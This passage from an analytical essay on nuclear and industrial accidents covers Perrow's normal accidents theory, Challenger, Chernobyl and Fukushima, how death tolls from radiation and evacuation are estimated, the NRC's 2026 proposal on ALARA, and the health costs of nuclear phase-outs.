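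Safety experts at Babcock and Wilcox understood how much worse the event could have been. They drafted a memorandum warning plant owners against turning off the emergency cooling, but the company never sent it. NRC inspectors concluded that the event had no lessons for other plants. One inspector, James Creswell, disagreed and kept pressing the issue until he reached two of the agency's commissioners in early March 1979. On 29 March, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, one of the commissioners asked the staff for a report.

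The commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that people in the industry and the NRC often raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure that the results reached the operators. It also criticized confusing procedures and a control room where trivial signals obscured important ones. Given these defects, its members were convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

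They meant that an accident was inevitable in an industry run that way. They asked for fundamental changes in organisation and attitudes but did not conclude that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better management would not be enough. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that engineers cannot make some systems safe by adding warnings and safeguards, because each addition makes the system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail.

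He later set out the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Engineers prepare for single failures with backups and alarms. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators.

Two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make this likely. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a breakdown in the middle has no mysterious effects near the end. Tight coupling means that a system has little slack. Its processes cannot be delayed, their order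 is fixed, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled because its fuel kept producing heat while the operators were trying to work out what was happening.

Perrow placed technologies and organisations on a chart with these two dimensions. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
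| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected "system accidents", his other name for normal accidents, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are very rare. A burst dam can kill thousands of people without being a system accident, since the cause is usually a failed component that someone could have made stronger. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but they are loosely coupled, so they can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

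Such systems are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and improvising locally may upset another part of it. Complexity requires decentralised control, because the operators closest to a strange fault have the best chance of understanding it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

He based his policy on the chart and, Piccard explains, on a comparison of each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought they were very dangerous and had affordable alternatives. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research. He was prepared to tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

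The result depends heavily on what counts as a danger. Perrow considered only accidents, so he left out the harm that coal and oil do through ordinary pollution. If a country replaced its reactors with coal-fired power stations, the pollution might do more harm than the reactor accidents would have. He also put chemical plants in the tolerable group a few months before Bhopal. In the later article, he was more open to keeping risky technologies if their owners made them smaller, less tightly coupled and farther from cities, though he still wanted to shut some down.

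### How to test the theory

Perrow's theory is hard to refute. A long period without a system accident does not count against it, because such accidents are supposed to be rare. When a disaster occurs, an analyst who finds a serious mistake can classify the disaster as a preventable component failure. Perrow did this with Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl, judging all three "clearly avoidable". That leaves Three Mile Island as his main example among the best-known accidents.

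Even Three Mile Island fits Perrow's account imperfectly. Nobody at the plant expected the combination of failures, but people at Babcock and Wilcox had described its most dangerous part more than a year earlier. The operators could not understand the interaction partly because nobody had passed on the warning. Perrow can reply that some warnings will always get lost in a complex organisation, but that is a claim about how people handle information, and it leaves the reactor's structure explaining less of the accident.

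Analysts also need a way to measure complexity and coupling without knowing which plants have had accidents. Otherwise they may call a plant complex just because it had an accident. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker (1999) measured both properties in the petroleum industry and that their results supported his theory. However, a study of one industry provides little evidence about whether the theory applies to technologies as different as aircraft and banks.

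Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also does not establish how often they will happen. A reactor that melts down on average once in 1,000 years and one that does so once in a million years will both have an accident eventually. His argument, like the problem of common-cause failures in risk assessment, is a reason to distrust very low estimates, but he offers no alternative estimate.

### Organisations that rarely fail

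Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick were among the leading researchers who instead studied why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management, and called such organisations high-reliability organisations.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list four features that these researchers identified. Everyone in the organisation agrees that safety matters as much as performance. Staff share a culture that lets them act independently within central rules, which is meant to escape Perrow's dilemma. They learn from accidents and near misses, and they use backups extensively.

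Dulac and colleagues criticise this work. By one of Roberts's definitions, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. But one can imagine a disaster in almost any second of a dangerous activity, so an organisation could have an accident every day and still qualify.

They also argue that the cases do not contradict Perrow, because the organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can delay flights in bad weather. Safety was also almost the only goal of these organisations, while a company or a space agency must constantly weigh it against other goals.

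These are good objections to the claim that culture alone can make a complex system safe. They also weaken Perrow's pessimism, since air traffic control became safer when people loosened its coupling. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow treated backups as the only way to improve safety. Backups can do harm. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also make a system safer by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or simplifying the design. And they can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a shipwreck.

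The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for the optimists, because the armed forces had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found alarming episodes in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them before they left the ground.

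Someone caught the mistake in time, so optimists could say that the system worked. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder for them to answer. As Perrow summarizes it in *Accidents, Normal*, military units put their own interests first, often failed to learn from accidents, and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse. Perrow is hardly a neutral judge of Sagan's comparison, which he says exposed weaknesses in the theory that rivals his own. But the pattern resembles what happened to the warning from Davis-Besse.

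### Challenger and the acceptance of known faults

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets did not close a joint properly in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. The evening before the launch, they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

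The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied years of NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had mostly followed the rules. She rejected the view that they had gambled with other people's lives to keep to a schedule. When the shuttle's booster seals first showed damage, engineers analysed it, decided that there was enough margin and approved the next flight. Its safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. When the next damage was slightly worse, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

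The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, found a similar gap in estimates of risk. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the engineers were right that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of loss, the chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 22 per cent. On the managers' figure, it was 0.025 per cent. The accident therefore supported the engineers' estimate, under which a loss by then was almost 900 times as likely. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

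The second was Columbia. A piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle during its launch in 2003. Foam had been striking shuttles for two decades, and each safe landing made the problem look less urgent. Dulac and colleagues add that before the accident, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers counting down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station, while managers kept saying that safety came first.

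Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance is a convincing explanation of how NASA came to launch Challenger, but it is less useful for identifying the next accident in advance. Organisations must accept some departures from the plan to operate at all. Of the more than 4,000 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, over 3,000 had waivers allowing flight despite unresolved problems. The fatal waiver was easy to identify only after the accident. Perrow makes the same point about investigations in general, noting that investigators who find two bad conditions at a wrecked plant rarely check how many safe plants have them too.

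### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They had postponed the test for several hours because grid controllers asked them to, and the reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. To raise it again, the operators withdrew most of the control rods. During the test, more of the cooling water turned to steam, which in this type of reactor speeds up the chain reaction. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods back into the core. The rods' graphite sections entered the lower core first, displacing water and increasing the power there, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

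The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its first report, INSAG-1, later that year. It relied on the Soviet government's account, which stressed that the operators had broken the rules. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but nobody who had designed the reactor stood trial.

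With more information available, the group revised its judgement in INSAG-7 (1992) and put much more weight on the reactor's instability and the design of its control rods. Soviet engineers had observed the dangerous effect of the rods at another plant in 1983, but by 1986 nobody had corrected it or made sure that operators understood it. Some of the alleged violations also turned out not to have broken any rule. For example, INSAG-1 had claimed that running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat was forbidden, but it was not. The group still thought that the operators had acted badly, especially in running the reactor with so few control rods in the core.

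INSAG-1 introduced the term "safety culture", meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how seriously an organisation treats safety. INSAG-7 applied it to designers and regulators as well as operators. This corrected an injustice to the operators, but the term is easy to misuse. A poor safety culture cannot explain an accident if the accident is the only evidence for it. The term is useful when it refers to things an inspector could have observed beforehand, such as a hazard that engineers had reported and nobody had fixed.

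At Fukushima, the earthquake had already cut off the plant's outside power when the tsunami flooded the backup generators. As the cores melted over the next few days, hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings. An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". It found that the operator, TEPCO, and the regulators had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off all power, and that the regulators had repeatedly given way to the company they were supposed to control.

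In the English version of the Fukushima report, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese cultural habits, such as a reluctance to question authority. He said other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. This is a strange conclusion for such a critical inquiry, because if anyone would have acted that way, it is hard to see why these particular people deserve blame. The commission's evidence of specific warnings and delays is a much better basis for judging them.

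### Responsibility among many people

These inquiries were fairer than the first reports, but they made it harder to say who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that none of them may seem responsible for the result. At Babcock and Wilcox, for example, one employee might have assumed that another would send the memorandum.

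But people can share responsibility for an accident without each being less to blame. If ten managers each read a serious warning and ignore it, all ten may be fully at fault. It is fairer to judge each person by what they knew or should have found out, and by what they had the power to do. By this standard, the operators at Three Mile Island bear little blame, because they followed their training and their instruments gave misleading readings. People outside the control room who knew about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse and could have warned other plants bear much more.

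Blame is harder to assign for Challenger, because the managers knew about the damaged seals but their colleagues and procedures had taught them that the damage was acceptable. They are less culpable than people who knowingly gamble with lives, but they are not completely excused, because engineers told them of the danger the night before the launch. When Columbia was lost 17 years later, NASA had different managers but was again treating a known fault as normal. This suggests that the organisation was responsible too, and punishing the people who launched Challenger would not have prevented NASA from repeating the mistake.

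Blaming the organisation is also dangerous, because everyone inside it can then feel innocent. Blaming the operators is usually more convenient. Perrow notes that a company that blames its operators needs only to retrain or replace them, whereas blaming the design may mean an expensive overhaul.

If Perrow is right that some accidents are inevitable, we cannot reasonably blame an operator for an accident that nobody in the same position could have prevented. But the accident was inevitable only once the plant was running, and somebody chose to build it. Perrow describes risky technologies as "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned", in a passage that the internet research group CAIDA quotes. On this view, inevitability increases the responsibility of those who approve a plant, because they cannot treat an accident as bad luck if they knew that one would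 come.

Being able to predict an accident does not by itself make it wrong to build. Railways and hospitals also cause deaths we can predict with near certainty, yet few people would close them. Whether it is wrong to build also depends on how bad the accident could be, how often it would happen and what the alternatives would cost. Perrow judges the harm and the alternatives, but not the frequency. His case for abandoning nuclear power is therefore strongest for someone who thinks a sufficiently terrible accident is unacceptable at any realistic frequency.

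People who expect an accident and still decide to build should choose simpler and more loosely coupled designs where they can, even if these are somewhat less efficient, and prepare for the failures that remain. The Kemeny commission similarly wanted the industry to do everything possible to prevent another serious accident, while assuming that one might happen anyway.

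## Counting the harm of an accident and of the response to it

Perrow's case against nuclear power depends on how much harm nuclear accidents do, and people disagree about that even for Chernobyl, where published estimates of the death toll range from fewer than 50 to nearly a million. At Fukushima, the evacuation probably killed far more people than the radiation ever will, and some economists think shutting down reactors afterwards killed even more.

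### Why Chernobyl's death toll varies so much

The lowest death tolls for Chernobyl include only deaths that doctors could trace to the accident. Two workers died within hours of the explosion, and 28 workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness over the next few months. Several thousand people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually curable, and a few died. In *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, counted fewer than 50 confirmed radiation deaths.

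Doctors usually cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer, so researchers estimate the remaining deaths with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the smallest doses. The unit of dose is the sievert, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of one. In a common version of the model, each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

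The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimated in its 2008 report that about 500 million Europeans outside the three worst-hit countries received an average of 0.3 mSv over 20 years. The model then gives:

500,000,000 people × 0.0003 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 7,500 deaths

Each person's added risk is about one in 67,000, so the toll is large only because the population is large. The average American receives the same dose every 18 days from natural sources and medical scans, based on the annual figure in Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

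No health survey could confirm these deaths. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, cites an estimate that 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. At that rate, about 100 million of the 500 million Europeans would die of cancer anyway. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 9,000 in either direction, so even perfect records could neither reveal 7,500 extra deaths nor rule them out.

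Projections of the harm from Chernobyl differ mainly because they cover different populations. The Chernobyl Forum covered the 600,000 or so people who received the highest doses. *Health Effects of the Chernobyl Accident and Special Health Care Programmes* (World Health Organization, 2006) added about five million residents of less contaminated areas. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) covered most of Europe. *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), written for a Green member of the European Parliament, included the whole world.

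| Projection | People included | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | About 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization | The same people and about 5 million others in the three countries | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | About 570 million Europeans, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
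| Fairlie and Sumner | The world's population | 30,000 to 60,000 |

The Forum's estimate of 4,000 deaths and Fairlie and Sumner's estimate of 60,000 are therefore compatible, and quoting the smaller number as the whole toll leaves out most of the people exposed.

The estimated death toll also depends on the assumed risk per sievert. The Forum expected about 2,200 deaths among 200,000 clean-up workers who had received roughly 100 mSv each, which implies a risk of 11 per cent per sievert. Many analysts halve the risk for small doses received slowly, because cells have time to repair the damage, but the NRC concedes that the size of this correction is a judgement. Fairlie and Sumner used both 5 and 10 per cent, so their upper figure is twice the lower one.

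*Chernobyl* (2009), by Yablokov, Nesterenko and Nesterenko, reached its estimate of nearly a million deaths by a different method. It compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to radiation. But smoking, drinking and the collapse of the Soviet economy also raised death rates in those years. The method had no way to separate these causes from radiation, so the estimate is not credible.

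UNSCEAR refuses to project deaths from very low radiation doses because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable. This is reasonable for a scientific committee, but a government choosing between energy sources needs an estimate, and leaving the deaths out has the same effect as counting them as zero. The government would do better to report the toll in parts: fewer than 50 confirmed deaths, perhaps 4,000 among people whose doses were high enough for the evidence to be fairly good, and tens of thousands if the model also holds for very low doses.

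### The American dispute over low doses

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the no-threshold model and a rule based on it, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are within the legal limits. He asked the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

Two months later, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory made a scientific case for the change. According to Reason, they found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. They wanted to replace the existing approach with annual limits of 50 mSv for workers, the same as now, and 5 mSv for the public, five times the current limit.

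The lack of significant results in small studies is weak evidence of safety, because they would miss a small effect even if it existed. Large studies have found one. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers and found that deaths from solid cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, a unit that equals a sievert for the most common kinds of radiation. If 20 per cent of people die of such cancers anyway, that is an increase of about 10 percentage points per sievert, in line with the higher projections for Chernobyl. The estimated increase per gray was even larger, though less certain, among workers who received less than 100 milligrays. This is evidence against a threshold for harm near 100 millisieverts, but not against one at a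 few millisieverts, where most of Chernobyl's projected deaths would occur.

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and kept the linear model. It found no alternative ready for use and no scientific basis for a threshold. It also cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, far below the annual limit for workers. But it proposed replacing ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach", under which operators would have to take specified measures as expected doses rise.

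The NRC complains that ALARA gives operators no clear point at which to stop reducing radiation doses. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit combined with an order to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that people differ over what is reasonable and thought the change was overdue.

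But the NRC already has a way to judge which dose reductions are reasonable. In its guidance, it values preventing one person-rem, which is 0.01 sieverts to one person, at $5,200. If the risk of death is 5 per cent per sievert, preventing one death is worth about $10 million. The NRC could have kept ALARA and told operators to stop when further reductions cost more than $5,200 per person-rem. It says that operators often spend much more, and that clarifying the rule would not solve the problem for good.

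The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep the model but objected to dropping the precaution that follows from it. Workers would be most at risk. On the 5 per cent figure, someone who received the legal maximum of 50 mSv every year for 20 years would have an extra 5 per cent chance of dying of cancer, so the limit alone is not very protective. The nuclear industry answers that doses will stay far below the limit. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told reporters that companies would keep trying to reduce doses, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Companies have a reason to do so, since work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

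In their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), eleven state attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. They complained that the NRC's review of developments in the field cited nothing published after 2021, the year the NRC had examined the science and kept ALARA. They also said the proposal would raise the allowed public dose from radioactive air emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. On the linear model, a person who received the whole increase every year for 70 years would have about a one in 1,900 added risk of death. But people living near a nuclear plant typically receive only 0.001 mSv a year from it, so the change would matter only if operators used much of the new allowance.

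The NRC estimated the savings to industry at about $9.5 million a year. That is very little for a change that affects thousands of hospitals, laboratories and companies as well as reactors, and it casts doubt on the claim that ALARA has been holding nuclear power back. The NRC says there are other benefits it could not quantify, such as faster design of new reactors.

The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, called the NRC's wider changes "deeply flawed" in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Public comment closed on 31 August. According to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the presidential order set a deadline of 23 November 2026, but a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 17 February 2027 for the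 final rule. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

### Radiation and evacuation at Fukushima

In its most recent full report on Fukushima, published in 2021, UNSCEAR found no documented harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. It expected any future increase in cancer to be too small to detect. Average first-year doses for adults in the evacuated towns were below 6 mSv. Doctors have found many thyroid cancers among the prefecture's children, but UNSCEAR attributed this mainly to ultrasound screening of about 300,000 of them, which detects small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

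In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had contributed to a plant worker's death from lung cancer and compensated his family. The compensation decision does not prove that radiation caused the cancer. *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, 2012) used the no-threshold model to project about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

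The evacuation after the Fukushima nuclear accident did more harm than the radiation. About 160,000 people left their homes, some on government orders and others by choice. Local panels in Japan certify "disaster-related deaths", which include deaths from interrupted medical care, exhausting moves and suicide. Fukushima prefecture has recorded about 2,300 of these, mostly among elderly people.

Some of Fukushima's related deaths were due to the earthquake and tsunami, which also drove people from their homes. The neighbouring prefectures of Iwate and Miyagi suffered the same disaster without a meltdown, and related deaths there came to about a tenth of direct deaths. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 1,600 people in Fukushima, so the same ratio would give around 160 related deaths. This suggests that the nuclear emergency accounts for roughly 2,100. The comparison is crude, since panels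 differ in how readily they certify a death as related, but only a very large difference could explain the whole gap.

In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes near the plant. After the evacuation, residents died at 2.7 times the earlier rate. The risk varied widely between homes, which suggests that better transport and care could have prevented many of the deaths.

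Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimated that the evacuation prevented at most 245 radiation deaths, so it probably killed more people than it saved. But the officials who ordered it did not know how much radiation would escape, or that the wind would carry most of it out to sea. It was reasonable to move healthy people away for a few days as a precaution, but not to move frail patients without medical support. Keeping towns empty for years was a separate decision, made when officials knew much more about the doses.

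In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of these longer relocations with the life expectancy gained by the people moved. By this test, relocation was unjustified for about three-quarters of the 335,000 people moved after Chernobyl and for everyone moved after Fukushima.

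### Displacement, lost land and fear

An evacuee who survives may still have lost a home, a job and most of their neighbours, and a death toll includes none of this. One way to enter it is to compare a year of displacement with a year of normal life. Suppose that 150,000 people are displaced for five years, and that each year is 5 per cent worse for them than a year at home. The loss is:

150,000 × 5 × 0.05 = 37,500 years of healthy life

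That is equivalent to about 940 deaths of people who would each have lived another 40 years. The 5 per cent is invented, and a survey of evacuees could give a very different figure. But leaving displacement out of the count treats its harm as zero, which is certainly wrong.

Land is easier to price, because analysts can use what it would have sold for or produced. But if the price of a house falls because people fear the area, an analyst who adds up the lost value of the house, the owner's displacement and the fear itself may count parts of the same loss more than once. Prices also leave out what a town is worth to the people who live there, since a family that receives the full value of its house cannot use the money to bring its neighbours back.

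Fear caused serious harm after Chernobyl. The Chernobyl Forum considered mental health effects to be the accident's largest public health problem. Doses in Greece were very low, but *The victims of Chernobyl in Greece* (Trichopoulos et al., 1987) estimated that women there ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies because they feared radiation damage to the baby.

Losses caused by fear of radiation belong in the count even though the fear was mistaken, because they would not have happened without the accident. A safer reactor would have prevented both these losses and the radiation deaths, but early, honest information could have prevented much of the fear even after the explosion. Governments should therefore list the two kinds of harm separately. Otherwise they may treat fear as an unavoidable effect of nuclear power, when part of it results from their own secrecy.

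### Deaths from giving up nuclear power

The response to an accident can also cause harm far from the accident site. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima and burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether the higher prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less.

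The accident created a natural experiment because each Japanese region had its own power company and some relied on nuclear power much more than others, so electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 per cent. The economists estimated how far households cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how much this increased deaths in very cold weather. For 2011 to 2014, they found at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of Japan's population.

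"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concluded that stopping nuclear production after the Fukushima accident killed more people than the accident itself. It compared an estimated 1,280 deaths from higher electricity prices in Japan's largest cities with an earlier count of 1,232 evacuation deaths. The official evacuation count has since risen to about 2,300, so the conclusion now depends on deaths in the rest of the country. If the effect of prices was the same everywhere, the national figure would be about 4,600, but rural households may heat their homes differently.

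Another objection is that prices were not the only thing that changed, since the government also ran campaigns to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns led people to use less air conditioning and increased deaths on very hot days. This supports the claim that the shutdown was deadly, but it makes it harder to attribute a particular number of deaths to prices. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating for the elderly while the reactors were off.

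Germany's nuclear phase-out caused harm mainly through air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to train a statistical model of when each plant would run, then estimated what would have happened if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. Coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version, they estimated that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the published version, they estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

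Critics reply that the closures did not force Germany to burn coal. Germany could have taxed coal more heavily or built wind farms faster, so perhaps its coal policy is to blame. That is a fair point about responsibility, but closing the reactors still did harm, because the wind and solar power Germany built could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The critics would be right about the harm only if the closures persuaded Germans to build more renewables. This may be partly true, but the economists' model cannot be used to test this because it takes the growth of renewables as given.

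The result also depends on which of Germany's earlier plans is used as the baseline. A 2002 law would have closed the reactors by the early 2020s, but the government had extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima. The accident brought the closures forward by much less compared with the 2002 law than compared with the extension.

Researchers calculate deaths from pollution much as they do deaths from radiation, by multiplying a small added risk by a large population. Somebody who dismisses the projected deaths from Chernobyl because nobody can identify the victims should be just as doubtful about deaths from German coal. The evidence is better for air pollution, though, because studies have found higher death rates at the concentrations that people in cities breathe.

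Even a pessimistic accident rate probably does not justify the German decision. At Raju's observed rate of one core-damage accident in 1,906 reactor-years, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would together have had one about every 190 years. To match 1,100 pollution deaths a year, each accident would have to kill about 210,000 people. Including lost land and displacement makes the comparison closer. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the phase-out costs between about €570 billion and €1.5 trillion per avoided accident. The Japanese government estimates the damage at Fukushima at around $200 billion, but the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, has published estimates of over $600 billion. Only the highest damage estimates come near the lowest estimate of what the phase-out costs. Germans could still defend the closures if they think a much worse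 accident is possible, or that an accident is worse than the same harm spread over many years.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang found that the growth of nuclear power slowed sharply after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, mainly in democracies. They estimated that the extra pollution from fossil fuels burned instead led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

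This estimate is much less certain than the German one, because nobody can observe how many reactors the world would have built without Chernobyl. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978. Costs were rising, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and Three Mile Island had already made regulators stricter. The contrast between democracies and other countries is some evidence that public opinion mattered, but the two groups also differed in their economies and how they financed power stations.

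If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people and each loses 15 years, the total is 900,000 years of life. Even if the estimated loss from the missing reactors is 100 times too high, the actual loss from them would still be larger than that.

### Warning or overreaction

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained the public reaction behind these costs without treating it as irrational. He argued that an accident has "signal value", meaning that people learn from it how likely similar or worse accidents are. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm because people already know how trains crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause far more alarm because people take it as a sign that experts do not understand the danger. Slovic used this to explain why Three Mile Island cost the industry so much although it killed nobody.

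The reaction can be rational. When there is little operating experience, a first accident may double the estimated accident rate. Suppose a country plans to run 100 reactors for another 30 years and raises its estimate from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 5,000. It now expects 0.6 accidents in that time instead of 0.3. If a typical accident would kill 1,000 people, the expected number of future deaths has risen by 300, even if the accident that prompted the change killed nobody.

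Those 300 deaths do not belong in the accident's own toll. The accident revealed a danger that already existed, and learning about a danger is useful. The count should include the harm the response causes, weighed against the future harm it prevents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more suspicious of strong reactions. In *Probability Neglect* (2002) he argued that when people imagine a frightening outcome vividly, they pay little attention to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment that Rottenstreich and Hsee described in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock:

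| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The students were sensitive to probability when only money was at stake, but hardly at all when they imagined pain. Their choices were hypothetical and involved a brief shock, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge the risks of reactors. Sunstein still thought governments should take public fear seriously, since fear is itself a harm and can have other harmful effects. He thought they should try to inform people before adopting expensive rules against tiny risks.

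Slovic and Sunstein can both be right, because people may learn something real from an accident and still react too strongly. One can separate the lesson from the overreaction by asking what the accident revealed about the particular plants in question, and whether people would change their minds if the danger turned out to be smaller. Japan had good reason to stop its coastal reactors while engineers checked their defences. For Germany, the failure of Japan's regulator was more relevant than the flood, but it was a reason to examine German plants and their regulators before deciding to close the plants.

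Probability neglect may also explain why people feared the alternatives to nuclear power so little. Coal pollution kills people every year, but no memorable event makes those deaths vivid. Because the effects of coal pollution are already well known, the public also learns almost nothing new from them.

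## Consent, fairness and the limits of counting deaths

Even a complete count of deaths, illness and displacement would leave out some of what people find wrong with an accident. For example, most of the people that the gas leak at Bhopal killed in December 1984 had no say in the risk and gained little from the plant.

### The people beside the Bhopal plant

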